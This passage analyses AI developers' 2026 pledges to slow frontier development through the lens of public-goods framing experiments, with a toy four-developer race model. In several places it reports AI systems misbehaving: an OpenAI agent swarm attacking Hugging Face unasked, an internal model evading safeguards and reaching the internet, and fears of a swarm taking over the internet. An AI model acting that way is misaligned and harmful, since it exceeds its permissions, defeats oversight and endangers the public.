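When one contributor was enough, people contributed more to gain the prize than to keep it. When the group needed two or three, they contributed more to keep it, and the difference was largest when everyone had to contribute. *Framing effects in public goods* (2011), the published version, reports the same pattern in its abstract and says that prospect theory, the best-known theory with loss aversion, predicts all of it. The 2008 version called the result for the lowest threshold an exception to the prediction. Either account is compatible with the theory, because its prediction for that threshold depends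 on assumptions about how strongly people dislike losses and how they weigh probabilities.

Loss aversion is a weaker explanation of these results than it first appears. In the 2008 version, the researchers estimated from the students' choices that a loss counted 1.29 times as much as an equal gain, but the 95 per cent interval, from 0.88 to 1.70, includes 1, which would mean no loss aversion. With the estimated values, the theory also predicts that nobody contributes in either frame when the group needs all three to contribute, yet the frame made the most difference in that case.

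Expectations may explain more of it. When all three members of a group had to contribute, 55 per cent of students trying to keep the prize thought both others would do so, compared with 29 per cent of those trying to gain it. Students who believed their own contribution would be decisive were also much more likely to contribute. As in the Bonn experiment, though, students stated these beliefs only after choosing.

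The Alicante results with two contributors required out of three are the opposite of what Sonnemans and his co-authors, and Cartwright and colleagues, found with three out of five. Changing groups, private costs and instructions worded in terms of gaining or losing a prize could each explain the difference. A threshold therefore doesn't favour one frame in general, and the number of contributors required may matter as much as whether there is a threshold at all.

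### Resources that regrow, and people who depend on them

In all of these games, overuse in one round does not reduce what is available in the next, as it does with real stocks of fish or timber. *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* models a resource whose stock depends on how much people took in the previous period. If the resource regrows fast enough, the dilemma disappears and selfish users preserve it indefinitely, while slower growth leads to depletion. For example, consider four crews that share a fishery equally. If one fish left in the water becomes five, the crew that left it gets 1.25 fish back and gains by waiting. If it becomes only two, the crew gets half a fish back and does better to catch it now.

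In the laboratory, favourable regrowth was necessary but not sufficient for people to manage the resource well. It also mattered whether a group had enough people willing to follow a costly rule. That experiment did not compare giving with taking. Brewer and Kramer's did, and its participants were more restrained in taking than generous in giving, but this is weak evidence that depletion reverses the effect of the frame.

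None of the experiments described here compared the frames among people who live off a shared resource, such as fishers or herders. Isaksen and colleagues expect benefit wording to do little for overfishing, deforestation or pollution, because carrying on becomes more profitable when others hold back. They suggest it would need help from arrangements such as taking turns or agreeing on a plan. Cartwright and colleagues are more hopeful about its use in company security, where preventing a serious breach depends on enough employees being careful with suspicious emails. They expect staff to respond better to hearing that their care keeps the company safe than to hearing that carelessness puts it at risk, but they had not yet tested this in a workplace.

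## Which frame fits restraint in AI development

In the laboratory, the experimenter decides where the tokens start and tells everyone. Nobody sets or announces a starting point for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. In 2026 several of them promised to slow down, and some did. Whether a company that slows down is giving something up or leaving something alone depends on what would have happened otherwise, and the companies' pledges are based on different assumptions about that.

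### What the developers promised

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The company promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise did not depend on what rivals did, but Anthropic could revise it and had warned that it might if other developers weren't keeping similar commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an insider who pushed for the later change, describes this warning.

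Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and linked pausing to what its competitors do. The July edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), explains this as a collective action problem, because if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly, models that could replace all its researchers and engineers or that double the pace of AI progress.

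- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

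These commitments resemble a completed table from the strategy method. In the row where every serious competitor is careful, Anthropic matches them. If competitors are close and careless, it promises nothing, although it would "strongly consider" pausing anyway. The students' tables were based on the average, so if two of the other three contribute 20 tokens and the third contributes nothing, someone who matches exactly still contributes about 13. Anthropic's rule is based on the least careful competitor, so a single careless one releases it from the promise.

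OpenAI slowed down after incidents involving its own models. In July a swarm of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without being asked to. During the security effort that followed, the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had evaded its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Neither account mentions OpenAI making these steps conditional on what its rivals did.

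By August the whole AI frontier seemed to have slowed. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this to a yellow flag in motor racing, when all drivers slow down and nobody may overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own and left the limits to coordination. Its unconditional commitment was therefore to give something, while slowing the field, which means forgoing something, depended on others.

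Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to admit evaluators too. But by December, according to Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies were letting evaluators in without giving them the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property.

At the end of September, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the results. The wording reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits them to this "regardless of whether this is required of companies". According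 to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories did not choose a common auditor or testing method. None of the four measures requires a company to train or release less.

Then on 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed pre-training, the long and expensive stage in which a model develops its basic abilities, for its next flagship model. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and no incident had prompted it. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

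| Pledge or action | Assumed starting point | Conditional on rivals? | Forgoes or supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's original promise to pause | No stronger model until the safeguards are ready | No | Forgoes |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Development continues | Yes, on its lead or on all rivals' safeguards | Forgoes |
| OpenAI's pause in September | Training continues | No | Forgoes |
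| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders have no such access | Not for Anthropic, and OpenAI followed | Supplies |
| White House accord | Development continues | No | Supplies |
| Anthropic's delay to January | Training starts in November | No | Forgoes, and supplies staff for safety |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A finished model is ready to use | No | Forgoes |

Most of these starting points are the company's own plans. The exception is the promise Anthropic dropped, under which the company had no claim to a stronger model until it had made that model safe.

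### Who owns a model that doesn't exist yet?

Of the three things a frame can change, externality wording is the easiest to identify here. Anthropic justifies its policy by the harm that careless development could do, whereas the signatories of the accord speak of building "a positive future". The description of the choice is also fairly clear. Pausing, delaying and waiting mean holding back, while appointing an auditor means providing something. "Pacing" is vaguer, and Amodei and Altman insist that it doesn't mean stopping.

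The starting allocation is harder, because the companies' tokens are future models and nobody has handed them out.

On the taking reading, safety is a stock that already exists. People can still understand and control most of what AI systems do, partly because the systems have been too weak to cause much trouble. Each advance uses up some of this stock unless safety research replaces it. Amodei's argument in September fits this reading, since he wants to slow capabilities down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. A company that trains nothing leaves the stock as it is, much as a player in Maintenance cooperates by withdrawing nothing.

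If restraint is read as giving, the developer already counts its planned gains as its own. It has bought chips, hired staff and raised money in anticipation of models it has yet to build. Anthropic went public eleven days before it announced its delay, and UA.News puts the amount it raised at $81.3 billion. Buyers of those shares presumably expected a next model. The companies' use of the word "delay" also fits this reading, because one can only delay something that was going to happen. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". Altman likewise accepts that pacing means going more slowly than would otherwise be possible, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

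The giving reading probably better describes how a company decides, because its managers compare a plan with a slower plan and the difference feels like a loss. People outside the company need not share that starting point, since they never agreed that the next model belonged to it and they bear much of the risk. Companies also have a reason to prefer the giving reading, because restraint earns more credit that way. The Nottingham students, for example, judged giving everything to be kinder than taking nothing.

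Anthropic's change of policy shows how much the starting point can matter. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the insider's post, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. For someone who believed this, the revision took out restraint that was already in the pool. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

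The change also affects how the November delay looks. If the 2023 promise still stood and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would only have been keeping its word by delaying. Under the new policy, the delay looks more like a gift. If revealed altruism is right, a company that promises less might get more credit from its rivals for the same restraint. But the rivals would also have had less reason to expect that restraint, and low expectations reduce cooperation in both frames.

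Companies may not even agree on the frame, since each could see its own pause as a sacrifice and a rival's as merely not doing something dangerous. In Nottingham, everyone in a group played the same game, so the results can't show what happens when players disagree about the frame. Such disagreement seems likely to make matching harder, since each player would think she had given more than she received.

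### Stopping, not starting and paying for checks

Once training is under way, it continues unless somebody stops it. Halting a run is therefore closer to giving than to leaving tokens alone, because it changes the status quo. The company has already spent money on the run, but it can usually save the partly trained model and resume later, so it may lose more time than work.

Not starting a training run best matches Maintenance, at least before anyone has set a date, because the restraint continues if nobody does anything. Once a company has scheduled the run and reserved the chips, not going ahead begins to look like giving something up. Status quo bias would therefore favour agreeing on limits early, while inaction still means restraint.

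A company, unlike a participant in an experiment, can influence this starting point. If it schedules a run for November and starts in January, it appears to give up several weeks. But if it had expected to start in January all along, it gives up nothing. Outsiders can't easily tell the difference, though evaluators with access to the company's plans could. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's November date was invented, but restraint can only be measured against a plan if the plan was real.

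The 14-day wait differs from the earlier cases because the model exists and the company could use it immediately. The company resembles a player in Provision who gives up some of the tokens in her private account.

Audits and embedded evaluators fit the giving frame under almost any reading. They don't exist until somebody provides them, they require money and staff time, and part of the benefit goes to other companies and the public. They can also make a pause more valuable to rivals, because rivals would know that it had happened.

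In both linear games, every token is either in a private account or in the pool, so forgoing private use and supplying the public good are the same act. AI companies can do one without the other. The White House accord allows a company to pay for auditors while training as fast as it can. A company can also leave its chips idle and do no safety work in the meantime. Amodei similarly thinks the 2023 calls to slow down made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then.

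Anthropic's delay combines the two. According to UA.News, dozens of capabilities engineers have moved to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following. But smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei acknowledges that it will make up some of the lost time. In the experiments' terms, the effective contribution is therefore less than six weeks of progress, plus whatever the transferred staff achieve.

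### When only one company can lead

In the linear games, a person also gives up the same amount by cooperating whatever the others do. A race for a lead is unlikely to work like this, as a small model can illustrate. Suppose four equally matched developers each decide whether to race or hold back. Those who race split a lead worth 12 equally, and if nobody races, all four split it. Each developer that races also makes the world more dangerous, which lowers the payoff of each of the four by 1.

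If all four hold back, each gets 3. If all four race, each still gets a quarter of the lead but loses 4 to the danger, and ends with −1. If one races alone, it gets 12 − 1 = 11, and the others get −1 each.

A second version changes only the danger. As soon as one developer races, everyone loses 10, and further racers add nothing to the loss.

| Other developers that race | Gain from racing, each racer adds danger | Gain from racing, one racer brings all the danger |
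|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | −1 |
| One | 5 | 6 |
| Two | 3 | 4 |
| Three | 2 | 3 |

In the first version, a player always gains by racing, so this is still a social dilemma. But the gain is four times as large when the others all hold back as when they all race. The payoffs are rival and resemble those in the Oslo common-pool resource game, where restraint by others made taking more profitable and the wording had no clear effect.

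The second version is a threshold game that requires everyone's cooperation. If a developer expects the other three to hold back, it should hold back too, because racing would earn it 2 instead of 3. If it expects even one of them to race, it gains by racing too, because the damage will happen whatever it does. The outcome therefore depends on what the developers expect of each other, and even a selfish company could keep its word if it trusted the others to keep theirs.

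Anthropic's policy fits the second version better, because it promises to match its competitors only if all of them are careful. Amodei's main worry fits that version too. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the entire internet, and it would take only one company to release it. Still, two careless companies are more likely to cause such an accident than one, so the real payoffs probably lie somewhere between the two columns.

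Both versions fit Amodei's claim that a company need not lose its commercial advantage if pacing is coordinated. A developer's share of the lead is 3 whether all four race or all four hold back, but it loses ground if it holds back alone. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies likewise wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The model leaves out developers that start behind, though, and a joint slowdown may suit them less because it preserves the leader's advantage. It also leaves out countries that don't join. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

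A company that is well ahead is in a different position, because it can wait for a while without being overtaken. Anthropic promises to delay only as long as it has a significant lead, which is when it has the least to lose by waiting. The promise is still useful, since the leading company may also be the first to build something dangerous.

Safety research has a different structure, because a single contributor may be enough. If one company publishes a technique that works, the others can adopt it. Amodei's "race to the top" relies on this and on competition for staff. He says that when recruits turn down other companies and tell them they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it.

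### What the experiments would predict

If AI restraint were a linear game, fewer people would match others' restraint under the taking reading than under the giving reading, as in Nottingham. A company that slowed down to set an example would get less of a response if its rivals saw it as leaving the safety margin alone. It would do better to present the delay as something given up, with a date and a cost that others could check.

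If safety requires every developer to contribute, the prediction could reverse. In the Alicante game where all three members had to contribute, people did so more often to keep a prize than to gain one, and expected more contributions from one another. This suggests that companies might cooperate more if they thought of safety as something everyone has and could lose. When one contributor was enough, people in the same experiment contributed somewhat more to gain the prize than to keep it, so the giving frame has a slight advantage for research that a single company can supply.

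The choice between the two frames therefore depends on the payoffs, and there is little evidence from threshold experiments. Other experiments, with a threshold of three out of five, found either more cooperation under the giving frame or no clear difference. Advising a company or government on wording from the Alicante result alone would be rash.

The events of 2026 fit the linear prediction in one respect. Altman quickly matched the offer to admit evaluators, but it is less clear whether restraint spread. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, but leading companies went on releasing advanced models, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. This could be because companies reciprocate gifts more readily than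 restraint. A simpler explanation is that companies give up far less by admitting evaluators than by slowing down. Amodei also points out that some ways of coordinating on pace are legally difficult without government support, whereas a company can admit evaluators on its own.

Verification might have mixed effects. In Cox and Stoddard's fixed groups, seeing one another's choices led more takers to cooperate fully but did little to reduce free riding. If developers see slowing down as leaving a common stock alone, evaluators' reports on each company may encourage some to comply fully but not persuade the rest. But with verification, a company such as Anthropic could also learn whether its condition for matching its competitors had been met, which Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know.

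The experiments give more support to enforcement. In the online quota experiment, takers broke the agreed rule more often than givers. When students could fine one another, cooperation in Maintenance rose to about the level in Provision. On this evidence, a voluntary cap on training looks like a weak kind of pledge, particularly if companies see it as a limit on what they may take.

Amodei has reached a similar view in a different way. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he now argues that only a law can ensure that everyone complies, and suggests giving the government the power to block training or releases. He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Eleven weeks after his first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that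 such rules impose fixed costs that large companies can absorb and small ones can't. His objection applies more to audits than to a waiting period, which would most burden the companies that would otherwise move fastest.

### From students to AI companies

The participants were individuals who could win or lose a few pounds. A company's decision to pause takes longer, involves managers, investors and sometimes governments, and may cost billions. In the second study by Isler and colleagues, the gap between Provision and Maintenance almost vanished among people who had to wait before deciding. If that finding holds up, careful deliberation in a company could remove much of the effect. Expert advice could too, to the extent that the gap comes from people misunderstanding their own payoffs. But the employees, voters and politicians who pressure companies may react to a headline much as participants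 react to instructions.

Participants also knew exactly what each choice would earn, whereas AI developers disagree about how dangerous the next model will be. A company that doubts the danger may race without seeing itself as a free rider. In the linear games, choices affected only members of the group, but an AI accident would also affect billions of people who have no say in how fast companies move. Even a pace that suited every company could therefore be too fast for everyone else.

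The most serious difference is probably the lack of rivalry in the experiments. A developer that holds back can lose its place to one that doesn't, and may not get it back, but a player in Maintenance faces no such risk. The student results are therefore better evidence about how people judge and reciprocate restraint than about how much restraint would remain in a race.

None of the experiments described here presents an AI race to people in both frames, and none uses language models as players. A direct test could use the four-developer payoffs above. In the giving version, each player would start with a planned model and decide whether to give it up. In the taking version, the group would start with a shared safety margin, and each player would decide whether to draw on it by building a model. The table would need only four rows, one for each possible number of other racers, so players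 could also be asked in every row what they think the others expect of them. Some groups could see mixed frames, with each player's own restraint described as a gift and the others' restraint as leaving the margin alone.

Researchers could cheaply run the same test on language models thousands of times, with small changes in wording. But the models may have learned from published work how people behave in public goods games, so their answers would be a poor substitute for people's. The models' answers would matter more if companies began to rely on AI systems for advice about when to pause.
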